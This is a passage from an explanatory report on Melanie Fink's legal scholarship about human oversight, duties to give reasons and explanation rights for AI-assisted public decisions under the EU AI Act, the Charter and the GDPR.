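# Melanie Fink on human oversight, explanation and remedies under the EU AI Act

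## Who Melanie Fink is and which laws the work concerns

Melanie Fink is Associate Professor of European Law at Leiden University. She studies how public authorities' use of artificial intelligence affects individual rights. Her writing on AI centres on human oversight of the system, the authority's duty to give reasons for its decisions, and the ways people can challenge those decisions. Most of this work concerns two pieces of EU law: the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the general law on artificial intelligence adopted in June 2024, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, which has the same legal status as the EU treaties.

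### From border guards to algorithms

Fink worked on border law before she turned to AI. Her Leiden doctorate of December 2017 dealt with Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, and Oxford University Press published the book, *Frontex and Human Rights*, in 2018. It examines responsibility in what the subtitle calls "multi-actor situations". Frontex works alongside officers from several member states, and when someone's rights suffer in a joint operation, it can be hard to establish who is responsible. Fink continued to work on this problem, according to the publication list in Leiden University's *Melanie Fink*, her Dutch-language staff page. The list includes a 2019 article on the EU's liability when it contributes to breaches by member states, a 2020 article on suing Frontex for damages, and a November 2020 blog post whose title attributes the problem to "blame-shifting" and an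 outdated remedies system.

Two research grants reflect her move towards automation. From 2021 to 2025, the Austrian Academy of Sciences funded her work on whether the EU's system of remedies gives victims of fundamental rights violations effective redress. A three-year Veni grant from the Dutch research council NWO (2025 to 2028) funds research on explanation rights and on "human-in-the-loop" mechanisms, a loose term for any arrangement in which a person takes part in an automated process. The English version of her Leiden University page groups her research under three themes: administrative justice in the automated state, accountability and access to justice in EU border management, and the relation between EU constitutional law and the laws that regulate digital technology.

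Fink (2021), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Access to Justice*, warned that AI in public administration may compound the problem of "many hands", where so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody is clearly responsible for it. The same problem arises with Frontex, but here one of the contributors is a machine. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had accepted that an authority may escape liability if it reasonably relied on another authority's assessment, and Fink wondered whether the same would hold for an authority that relied on an AI system. In January 2022 she organised a panel on AI and access to justice, which Leiden University's *Melanie Fink organised Panel Discussion on AI in the EU* (2022) records. According to Leiden Law Blog's *AI in the EU and Access to Justice*, the panel considered whether the EU's existing means of challenging public power still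 work in the face of automation. When she received the Veni grant, Fink described the new project in Leiden University's *Creating space for dignity and empathy* as touching on access to justice "in a new way for me".

Her main texts on AI are these:

- May 2021: the op-ed on access to justice, in *EU Law Live*, less than three weeks after the European Commission proposed the AI Act.
- 2022: *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, with Michèle Finck, in the *European Law Review*, on the duty to give reasons when EU bodies rely on AI.
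- 2023: *Article 41*, an essay with Giulia Gentile on the Charter's right to good administration in a digital setting.
- January 2025: *The Hidden Reach of the EU AI Act*, a post on Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, about how the AI Act can bring national authorities under EU standards of procedure.
- May 2026: "Human Oversight (Article 14)", a chapter in a commentary on the AI Act from Hart Publishing, which Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises. Her profile page dates the work to 2025.

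The texts from 2021, 2022 and 2023 comment on the Commission's draft. They criticize some gaps that the legislature later tried to fill, most obviously with Article 86, which gives people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions a right to an explanation.

### A traveller whom the system marks as a risk

A hypothetical example from Fink and Gentile illustrates most of the law. An officer refuses a traveller entry to the EU because an AI system has designated them a "security risk", and the traveller wants to know why. If the system is too opaque for the officer to see which factors produced the label, the officer can give no reason beyond "because the AI system said so".

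The traveller is hypothetical, but the same essay discusses a real EU scheme, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which partly automates the decision on whether people from outside the EU may enter. Fink's own example for the Veni project is similar. An authority rejects an asylum application because it considers the applicant a risk to public order. She argues that the law assumes a human made such a decision, for reasons that other people can follow even if they disagree.

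The officer's answer can have two kinds of cause. One is the "black box" problem. In Fink's 2021 account, the process that turns input into output can be so complex or opaque that not even the system's designers can tell exactly which variables determined the result. The essay with Gentile adds causes that have little to do with the mathematics. A company's intellectual property rights can keep the workings secret, and an officer may lack the expertise to read what is available.

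Fink describes automation bias, a fault on the human side, as a tendency to ascribe authority to an algorithm's suggestion and so to neglect other information, including signs that the suggestion is wrong. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act defines it similarly, as "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Even if the system shows its grounds, such as an unusual travel route and a name resembling one on a watch list, the officer could write a clear justification without having looked at the conference invitation and return ticket on the counter. Fink writes that such a justification may amount in substance to "because the machine said so". She uses nearly the same phrase for automation bias in 2021 and for the black box in 2023, but the two problems need different solutions. Making the system easier to understand helps with opacity but does not by itself make an officer consider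 other evidence.

### What the AI Act regulates, and from when

The AI Act sorts systems by the risk they pose. Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet strict requirements, and In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that most of the Act's requirements apply to this class. Some lower-risk systems have only transparency duties, such as marking synthetic images as synthetic. The Act leaves the large remainder mostly unregulated.

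Under Article 6(1) and Annex I, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product safety law already covers and that needs an outside conformity assessment. Under Article 6(2) and Annex III, a system is high-risk because of how it is used. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the fields in Annex III. The traveller's case falls under migration. Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk of harm, and one test is whether the system materially influences the outcome of the decision. It would be hard to argue that a label leading straight to a refusal does not.

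Duties under the Act depend on role. Under the definitions reproduced beside the article in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, outside purely personal activity. In the simplest version of the traveller's case, a software company is the provider and the border authority is the deployer. An authority that builds its own software and puts it into service under its own name is both. The officer is neither, but if the authority has assigned the officer to supervise the system, the officer is the overseer, whom Article 14 is meant to put in a position to understand, question and override it.

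In *The Hidden Reach of the EU AI Act*, Fink classes the Act as product safety legislation because it mainly regulates AI systems, including how people develop and deploy them. Few of its provisions deal directly with the decisions that authorities make based on a system's output. The traveller is complaining about such a decision and so needs other law as well, which is why Fink keeps returning to the Charter.

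The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with staggered starting dates. Its first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that deadline, an amending law took effect, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), generally known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It replaces the relevant part of Article 113. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Article 14 is in Section 2, so it is delayed too, but its wording is unchanged, as the consolidated version in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows. The amending law's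 preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities.

Public authorities can have even longer to comply. A high-risk system already in service when the new dates arrive is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A national border authority that installs risk-scoring software in the autumn of 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore use it for almost three years before Article 14 applies. Components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems, such as ETIAS, follow a separate transitional rule in Article 111(1). The amendments also loosened Article 4, on the AI literacy of staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any individual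 reaches a specific level.

### The Charter rights

The Charter already applies. Article 41, the right to good administration, contains several procedural rights, most of which are relevant to the traveller. Paragraph 2 gives people the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure against them, to access their own file, and to receive reasons. Paragraph 3 adds a right to compensation for damage that the EU causes.

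On reasons, the essay with Gentile relies on *Elf Aquitaine*, a judgment about a cartel fine. The Court of Justice held there that a statement of reasons must be clear and unequivocal enough for the court to review whether the decision is lawful, and for the person concerned to tell whether it may contain an error and contest it. Fink and Gentile apply this test to AI and conclude that "Because the AI system said so", which allows neither, fails the standard of Article 41. Their conclusion looks sound, since the traveller who hears only that a machine produced a label cannot tell whether it mixed them up with somebody else.

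The right to a hearing means that the traveller must have a chance to put their side before the decision becomes final, and the authority must take it into account. Fink and Gentile point out that the ETIAS rules provided for an appeal after a refusal but did not mention a hearing beforehand, and they expect Article 41 to fill that gap. They leave open whether a human has to hear the traveller or an automated tool would be enough.

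Article 41 binds the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the EU, but not the member states. This is unusual, because most other Charter rights also bind member states when they implement EU law. The Court seemed to read the article more broadly in *MM v Minister for Justice*, but it has more often followed the text, as in *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, a case against the Dutch foreign minister. That judgment also confirmed that a general principle of EU law with matching content binds national authorities when they act within the scope of EU law. If an EU agency turns the traveller away, they can invoke Article 41 itself. If a national border force does so under EU entry rules, they would plead the general principle and could demand much the same. Neither currently binds the company that wrote the software. Fink and Gentile raise the possibility of extending the right, or at least its values,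 to private firms that come to exercise something like public power, but they do not claim that the law already does this.

Article 47 of the Charter guarantees the right to an effective remedy. If an authority violates someone's rights under EU law, that person must be able to have the violation examined, ultimately by a court. This article does bind member states within the scope of EU law. In practice, the right to a remedy and the right to reasons depend on each other. A traveller who doesn't know the reasons for a decision has little to argue before a judge, and the Court of Justice often cites Article 47 when it requires authorities to give reasons.

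### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is also relevant to the traveller's problem. It gives people a right not to face decisions based "solely" on automated processing, including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, for example where a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards. Fink and Gentile read the article as requiring a human in most automated decision-making, and suggest that this human could also hear the person affected.

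A refusal at the border clearly has legal effects. But Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so read literally, it would not apply to a refusal signed by an officer, even if the officer did nothing except sign. The Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if a third party draws strongly on the score. The traveller could try to argue that the same applies to the security label. Their case might fall outside the GDPR altogether, though, because EU bodies have their own data protection regulation and separate rules govern police work.

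Even where it applies, Article 22 sets a different test from the AI Act's. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies the ways people take part in running AI systems, contrasts it with Article 14. The wording of Article 22 concerns whether a human was present in the chain of decision, whereas Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. An officer who approves every label without checking it does not meet the Article 14 standard just by being present.

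## What Article 14 requires and whether human oversight can work

Article 14 mainly concerns design. It sets out what a provider must do so that people can oversee a high-risk AI system, and most of it applies before the system reaches the border. It doesn't specify what the officer who sees the traveller's "security risk" label should decide. It also covers little about the office where the officer works, which Article 26, on deployers, addresses briefly.

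### The five paragraphs and the deployer's duty

The basic duty is in paragraph 1, which requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including the interface, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Most of the scholarly debate is about the word "effectively".

Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when a system is used as intended and when it is misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. Oversight is one of several safeguards, and under the same paragraph it matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, documentation and accuracy.

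Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the border software could prevent the officer from recording a decision before opening the traveller's file, or the provider's instructions could say that officers should open the file first. The wording allows either, but the instruction works only if the authority makes sure that officers follow it.

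Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the officer at the border they would look roughly like this:

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions. The officer might need to know that it often confuses people with similar names.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. The paragraph stresses this for systems that, like the border software, advise a person who then decides.
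- (c) Interpret the output correctly. "Security risk" could mean a match on a watch list or only a statistical resemblance to earlier cases.
- (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, for instance by admitting the traveller despite the label.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar.

The five items in paragraph 4 are all abilities, so on its wording, an officer who could override every label but never does so does not put the provider in breach.

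Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. This does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. The traveller's label is a risk assessment, so paragraph 5 would not help them. If a camera had matched their face to a photograph on a watch list, two people would in principle have to confirm the match, but legislation could remove that requirement because the traveller is at a border.

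Article 26(2) contains the deployer's central duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. For border control, these duties apply only from December 2027.

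### Authority, comprehension and environment

Fink's 2026 chapter on Article 14 organises the Act's requirements around three markers of effective oversight: the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system, and their working environment. The table below is this report's own sorting of the duties in Articles 14 and 26(2) under those markers.

| Marker | What the provider must enable | What the deployer must ensure |
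|---|---|---|
| Authority | Overriding or disregarding an output; stopping the system | The overseer has the necessary authority |
| Comprehension | Knowing the system's capacities and limits; interpreting its output; awareness of automation bias | The overseer has the necessary competence and training |
| Environment | A suitable interface; oversight measures for the deployer to carry out | The overseer has the necessary support |

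The law is least specific about the environment in which officers work. Neither article addresses how many cases an officer handles in an hour, or how repeatedly overriding the system affects an officer's career. "Support" could cover both, but Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's measures. An authority could give its officers a good interface, a day of training and formal power to override the system, but only ninety seconds per traveller.

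In an episode of the podcast *The Binary Agora* with Alba Ribera Martinez, which Leiden University summarises, Fink warns about civil servants who are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the understanding or time to influence them. She calls this setting the human up for failure.

### What the human is there to do

"Human in the loop" can refer to an engineer at the training stage, a civil servant who reviews individual outputs, or someone who can stop the system. Fink points out that these people have very different tasks. She distinguishes roles focused on the output, the process or accountability, and argues that oversight works best when an authority defines the goals of oversight in advance and gives people tasks they can do well. The following application to the refused traveller is an illustration and does not come from Fink.

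In an output-oriented role, the officer checks whether the label is right. This is hard if the system has drawn on thousands of earlier cases and the officer has only the traveller's passport and little time. Fink thinks people are not great at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs. In support of this view, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* the irony that organisations often introduce AI because they hope it will outperform human experts, and then ask the same experts to catch its mistakes. The officer does have an advantage when they have information the system lacks, such as the traveller's conference invitation and return ticket.

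In a process-oriented role, the officer makes sure the traveller gets a fair procedure. They ask about the purpose of the journey, look at the invitation, and consider the answer before the refusal becomes final. Fink calls this the "ear" that affected individuals are entitled to. Even a traveller whose label is correct has a right to be heard, so this role is valuable whether or not the officer judges risk better than the software. But the officer must be able to act on what they hear, and they can't if only a supervisor in another city can lift the label.

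In an accountability-oriented role, the officer answers for the decision. Naming the officer on the refusal gives the traveller and a court somebody to question. It can also mislead them if the outcome depended mainly on a risk threshold that a project team set a year earlier, and the officer had two minutes to decide and no access to the grounds. Whether an authority is liable when its staff follow a machine's advice is a separate question about remedies.

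The three roles require different things from the law. Checking outputs requires technical knowledge and evidence independent of the system. An officer giving a hearing needs time and discretion, and accountability requires a record of who decided what. Article 14(4) lists abilities that mostly suit the first role, in which Fink has the least confidence. She also warns against using human oversight as an excuse to weaken other safeguards, and says the person in the loop should not be all that stands between a great decision and "a complete disaster".

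### Experiments on people who oversee biased systems

Fink's claim that adding a human does not automatically make decisions safer or fairer is partly empirical, and the evidence for it comes from other researchers. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran one of the larger tests. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

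The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". To measure job performance, they had the applicants add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To measure creditworthiness, they had them play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The team trained models on the results, with a "generic" version that used gender and nationality among its inputs and a "fair" version that left them out. In the summer of 2023, each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. No AI was available to 460 professionals, while 474 received advice from the fair system and 477 from the generic one, which strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

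Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. Those using the fair system showed no preference for women, while those using the generic system discriminated against women and also disfavoured Italians. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one, although the researchers had told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

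Surprisingly, this happened without much deference to the system. Even when its overall grades for two applicants differed by two points, the professionals chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore diagnose algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice, rather than the automation bias one might have expected. An overseer can apparently resist a system most of the time and still pass on its discrimination. This fits poorly with Article 14, which names no psychological bias except automation bias.

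In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said they lacked feedback on whether AI-supported decisions were correct and wanted more guidance on when to override. They saw themselves as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published the full report in January and said it aimed to inform future standards and guidelines.

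People deferred much more in a hiring experiment at the University of Washington. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* gives the rate as 90%. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the researchers simulated the AI to control the amount of bias, and gave the four qualified candidates equal credentials. Participants may have deferred more because equal credentials gave them little to weigh against the advice, while the Joint Research Centre's professionals could compare age, income, education and interview scores. The two studies' percentages also measure different things, so they do not show how often people follow AI advice in general.

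Both experiments support Fink's doubts about people as checkers of outputs. Neither tested her more hopeful claim that a human can offer an "ear", because no applicant could speak to the person deciding. Neither study involved a public authority with a legal duty to hear anyone.

### What would make oversight effective

Shortly before the EU adopted the Act, Sterz and colleagues tried to define effective oversight by its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. In their view, an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The overseer must have causal power, meaning the ability to change the system or its effects, and epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help. The overseer also needs self-control, which a person may lose through exhaustion or a monotonous job, and fitting intentions, because a racist who oversees university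 admissions may meet the other three conditions and use those abilities to do harm.

Causal power and epistemic access roughly correspond to Fink's authority and comprehension, and self-control depends heavily on environment. Neither her markers nor Article 14 has an obvious counterpart to fitting intentions. The Joint Research Centre's results suggest that this omission matters, because the professionals' own preferences for certain applicants affected their choices with or without AI.

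Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. This makes Fink's point about civil servants more precise. By this definition, an officer who cannot change the outcome, or does not know enough to see that it is wrong, is not morally responsible for it, even if their signature makes them formally responsible.

Some of the paper's practical advice applies easily to the border. Officers could form their own view before they see the label, since seeing a score first can make people notice mainly the evidence that fits it. The authority should also be careful about which decisions it requires officers to justify. A duty to justify decisions can make officers more attentive, but if they must file a report only when they override the system, they may leave wrong labels in place.

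Enforcing these requirements raises further problems. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and they find little in the legislative history to explain why it names only automation bias. They also find that the Act gives the provider the explicit duty to enable awareness of this bias, although many of the bias's causes, such as workload, training and fatigue, lie with the deployer. They think Articles 14 and 26(2) can plausibly be read together to require deployers to enable awareness as far as they control those causes.

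Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as requiring only a notice, perhaps a line in the manual saying that people tend to trust machines too much. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Their interpretation is better, since a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does little to achieve the aim in paragraph 2. But a provider's lawyer would certainly point out that the text requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the bias.

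Automation bias is also hard to prove. A single refusal rarely shows it, because an officer who agrees with the system may have reached the same conclusion independently. Laux and Ruschemeier think that expert evidence about working conditions is the most practical route. An expert could, for example, examine timestamps in the system's automatic logs, which Article 26(6) generally requires deployers to keep for at least six months if they control them. If the logs show that the officer confirmed forty labels in ten minutes, a court would have some evidence of automation bias.

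Often there is also no agreed correct answer to compare a decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that promises a selection rate for minority groups of at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold and suggests unfairness. The deployer may still judge the process fair, since with such small numbers selecting one more woman would have removed the difference. The overseer also has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition.

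Two gaps remain even if companies and authorities do everything Article 14 requires. First, a provider may assess its own system as posing no significant risk because it only supports a human decision. Article 14 then does not apply, although people can over-rely on a supporting tool too. Second, in Laux and Ruschemeier's view, complying with Articles 14 and 26(2) does not prevent a decision from counting as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in the SCHUFA case. The traveller could therefore still argue that the software made the decision, even if the officer had all the required training.

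How an auditor would test compliance is also unsettled. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two approaches. With a checklist, the auditor asks whether there is a stop button and whether somebody has told the overseer about automation bias. This is cheap, but an arrangement can meet every item on the list even if the oversight fails. With an empirical study, the auditor watches overseers at work and measures whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. That requires expertise and money, the results may not apply to another office, and it is unclear how often the auditor would have to repeat the study after software updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an empirical study where the checklist gives no clear result. They warn that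 without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

Empirical testing seems well justified for public authorities that decide about entry or asylum. An authority could put known errors into a sample of cases and count how many its officers find. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people interact with AI, which would at least make such results harder to ignore. The EDPS, the EU's own data protection authority, also addresses oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which covers automation in general across many sectors and is therefore broader than Article 14, which is limited to high-risk systems.

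### The case for oversight, and a deeper objection

Oversight can still be useful. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, treat it as a means to achieve fairness and ask how far the Act provides a framework for that. Fairness often depends on facts about one person that no model has as an input, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study saw their value in judging an applicant's specific situation. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which human operators caught automated errors. They also describe a design in which the system decides alone when only one answer is plausible, and otherwise gives a person a short list that very probably contains the right one. On certain tasks, people who chose from such a list were more accurate. This design fits Fink's advice to match the task to the person, and it differs greatly from asking an officer to approve or reject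 a label the system has already chosen.

Ida Koivisto, a professor of public law at the University of Helsinki, accuses legal thinking of a naïve human exceptionalism, which assumes that a person's involvement improves a decision without explaining why. Leiden University's *Humans as a Legal Technology* (2026) summarises the talk she gave in April 2026 in a lecture series that Fink organises with Daria Morozova. Koivisto argues that rules on human oversight and human intervention have created "new humans", abstract figures to whom the law assigns functions and who differ from the civil servants already familiar in administrative law. The idea comes from discussions about technology, where a human is above all something that is not a machine, and Koivisto thinks it fits uneasily into law.

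She proposes treating software, human legal work and even mindsets alike as legal technologies. In the traveller's case, one would then ask whether the software, the officer's training and the border post's routines together produce a lawful decision. Having a human involved would not by itself count in their favour.

The criticism fits Article 14 better than Article 26. Article 14 mostly refers to "natural persons" without further qualification, while Article 26(2) requires competence, training and authority, which administrative law has long expected of officials. Koivisto and Fink agree that adding a person to the process resolves very little. But Fink gives people a particular task, listening to those affected, and Koivisto's argument requires a reason why the listener must be human. Fink and Gentile left that question open in 2023.

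## The duty to explain decisions made with AI

If the officer still refuses entry after hearing the traveller, the officer must give reasons. For EU bodies, this duty rests on both Article 41(2)(c) of the Charter and Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which requires legal acts to state their reasons. Fink points out that the authority must communicate the reasons without waiting for the traveller to ask.

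### What counts as a reason

Under *Elf Aquitaine*, both the traveller and a court must be able to check the decision. Suppose the stated reason for refusal is that the traveller's name and date of birth match a watch list entry. The traveller can reply that the entry concerns somebody else, and a judge can compare the entry with the passport. If the only reason given is the AI system's output, neither of them can check the decision.

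The same judgment connects reasons with the right to be heard. Fink and Gentile infer that an authority must consider what the person said and reflect it in the statement of reasons. A refusal that never mentions the conference invitation would be open to challenge even if the watch-list match was real. In ETIAS, the central system checks each application against databases and screening rules, and grants the authorisation automatically if it finds nothing. After a confirmed hit, a national office decides. Most applicants never meet an official, so the statement of reasons may be their only evidence that anyone considered what they said.

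Automation bias is harder for a court to detect than opacity. A judge will notice when a system is so opaque that the officer can give no reasons, but a clear justification could formally meet the *Elf Aquitaine* standard even if the officer simply accepted the system's label.

To address this, Fink's 2021 op-ed suggested that authorities could be required to tell people how they considered other available information or alternative outcomes. An authority refusing a traveller would then have to explain why the invitation and the return ticket did not outweigh the label. Part of this arguably already follows from the right to be heard, at least for information that the traveller supplied. The proposal would extend the duty to information in the authority's own files, such as ten earlier visits without incident.

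### The 2022 article with Michèle Finck

In *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, Fink and Michèle Finck, a law professor in Tübingen, asked whether the duty to give reasons can be meaningfully applied when EU bodies use AI to inform their decisions. They then examined whether the data protection law for EU institutions and the draft AI Act supply what the duty lacks. They concluded that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear, and that the more specific rules contained important safeguards but did not fill the gaps.

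Fink's op-ed identifies such gaps in the draft AI Act. Article 13 required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users, here the border authority, to interpret the output. Nothing obliged the authority to pass that information on to the traveller. Draft Article 52 required only that people be told an AI system was in use.

Fink asked how detailed the reasons must be. The authority could tell the traveller that the system rated them a risk, that it did so because of their route and a similar name on a list, or that the name alone would not have been enough. *Elf Aquitaine* rules out the first answer but gives little guidance on choosing between the other two. She also asked what the duty requires of a system's design, and named transparency, interpretability, explainability and contestability as candidates. A system can have one of these properties without another. A company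 can publish the code of a system that no human can follow, and a system that produces a readable explanation may still offer no way to correct a wrong input. An authority needs to know which properties the law requires before it buys the software.

Fink proposed that the AI Act should state expressly that the right to a reasoned decision covers AI, and that lawmakers should set benchmarks for complying with that right. She did not want people to have to establish these points through litigation.

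### The passenger-data judgment

In June 2022, the Court of Justice touched on the design question in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about the EU directive on passenger name records. Under the directive, airlines send booking data to national authorities, which screen it for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court upheld the directive, a decision EDRi regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022). But the Court held that the directive's requirement of pre-determined criteria excludes self-learning systems that can change those criteria, or their weighting, without human intervention or review. It added that opaque technology could make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger, and so deprive that passenger of an effective remedy. Finck and Fink wrote a newspaper article about the judgment that year.

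In *Evolving AI-based Automation*, the administrative law professors Galetta and Hofmann say that the Court's statement on machine learning is arguably an aside, not needed to decide the case. They read it as excluding systems that leave people unable to review which information counted, how the system processed it and by what criteria, rather than as banning the technology. This reading fits the Court's concern about remedies better than a literal one, because a developer could freeze a machine-learning model before use so that it no longer changes its own criteria, and the model might still be just as opaque.

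### The right to an explanation in Article 86

The final AI Act contains a right that the draft lacked. Under the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer if three conditions hold:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
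- The person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so the traveller would still have a claim if an officer had signed the decision.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 has substantial exceptions. It does not cover critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III) or the regulated products in Annex I, and EU or national law can restrict it further. AlgoSoc also points to the exemptions in Article 6(3), under which some systems in the fields listed in Annex III do not count as high-risk. Those exemptions do not apply to systems that profile people, so Article 86 would probably still cover the traveller's case, but it might not cover a tool that merely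 sorts incoming applications. Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide for it.

People may not be able to use the right yet. The European Commission's *Article 86* places it in Chapter IX, outside the part of the Act that the Digital Omnibus postponed. It therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But the Omnibus did postpone the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that no system meets the definition of high-risk before December 2027. The traveller could answer that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly. Even if the traveller is right, the provider does not yet have to make the system interpretable, so the authority may have little to explain.

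Simona Demková, a colleague of Fink's at Leiden, criticises the right on other grounds in MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*. Article 86 addresses only the deployer, although the provider holds the information about how the system works. She imagines an officer telling an applicant that a search in ETIAS led to the refusal and that someone checked the output manually. She thinks this explanation would most likely satisfy the text of Article 86, but it would not help the applicant prepare a defence, and the officer could not say whether the result came from discriminatory profiling.

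Demková, citing Fink and Finck, proposes reading Article 86 together with the duty to give reasons. Public authorities must already base decisions on full and adequate information, so she argues that they should have to consult the provider when they cannot explain an output themselves. For ETIAS, the officer would ask Frontex, which she treats as the algorithm's provider. This reading is persuasive for public authorities, but it offers less against a private employer or bank, which has no comparable duty under the Charter.

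### Explanations under the GDPR

In 2023, Fink and Gentile wrote that it was uncertain whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation and what that right would cover. The Court of Justice settled much of this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and she wanted to know how the assessment had been made. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result.

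The blog post *Right to explanation* reports that a copy of the algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The Court considered it adequate to explain how different personal data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. The traveller might be told, for example, that the system would not have produced the label if their date of birth had differed from the one on the watch list, and would then know which match to dispute.

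The credit agency had also relied on trade secrets. According to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision Making and Trade Secrets* (2025), a company cannot use them to justify a blanket refusal. If it believes disclosure would violate a trade secret, it must submit the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. This addresses one of the non-technical causes of opacity that Fink and Gentile identified, a provider's intellectual property rights.

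The ruling concerns automated decisions, so the more carefully an officer examines a traveller's case, the weaker the traveller's claim to an explanation under the GDPR. Article 86 is most useful here, because it also covers decisions to which a person made a real contribution. Galetta and Hofmann note that the separate data protection regulation for EU agencies also requires meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court's reasoning may well apply to that regulation too.

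### Which of the early criticisms still stand

The table compares the requests and criticisms in Fink's op-ed with the law at the end of 2026. The assessments are this report's own.

| Fink's point in 2021 | Position now |
|---|---|
| Users of AI have no duty to explain decisions to those affected | Largely met by Article 86 for Annex III systems, but the person has to ask |
| The law should say expressly that the duty to give reasons covers AI | Not met; Article 86 does not mention the Charter right |
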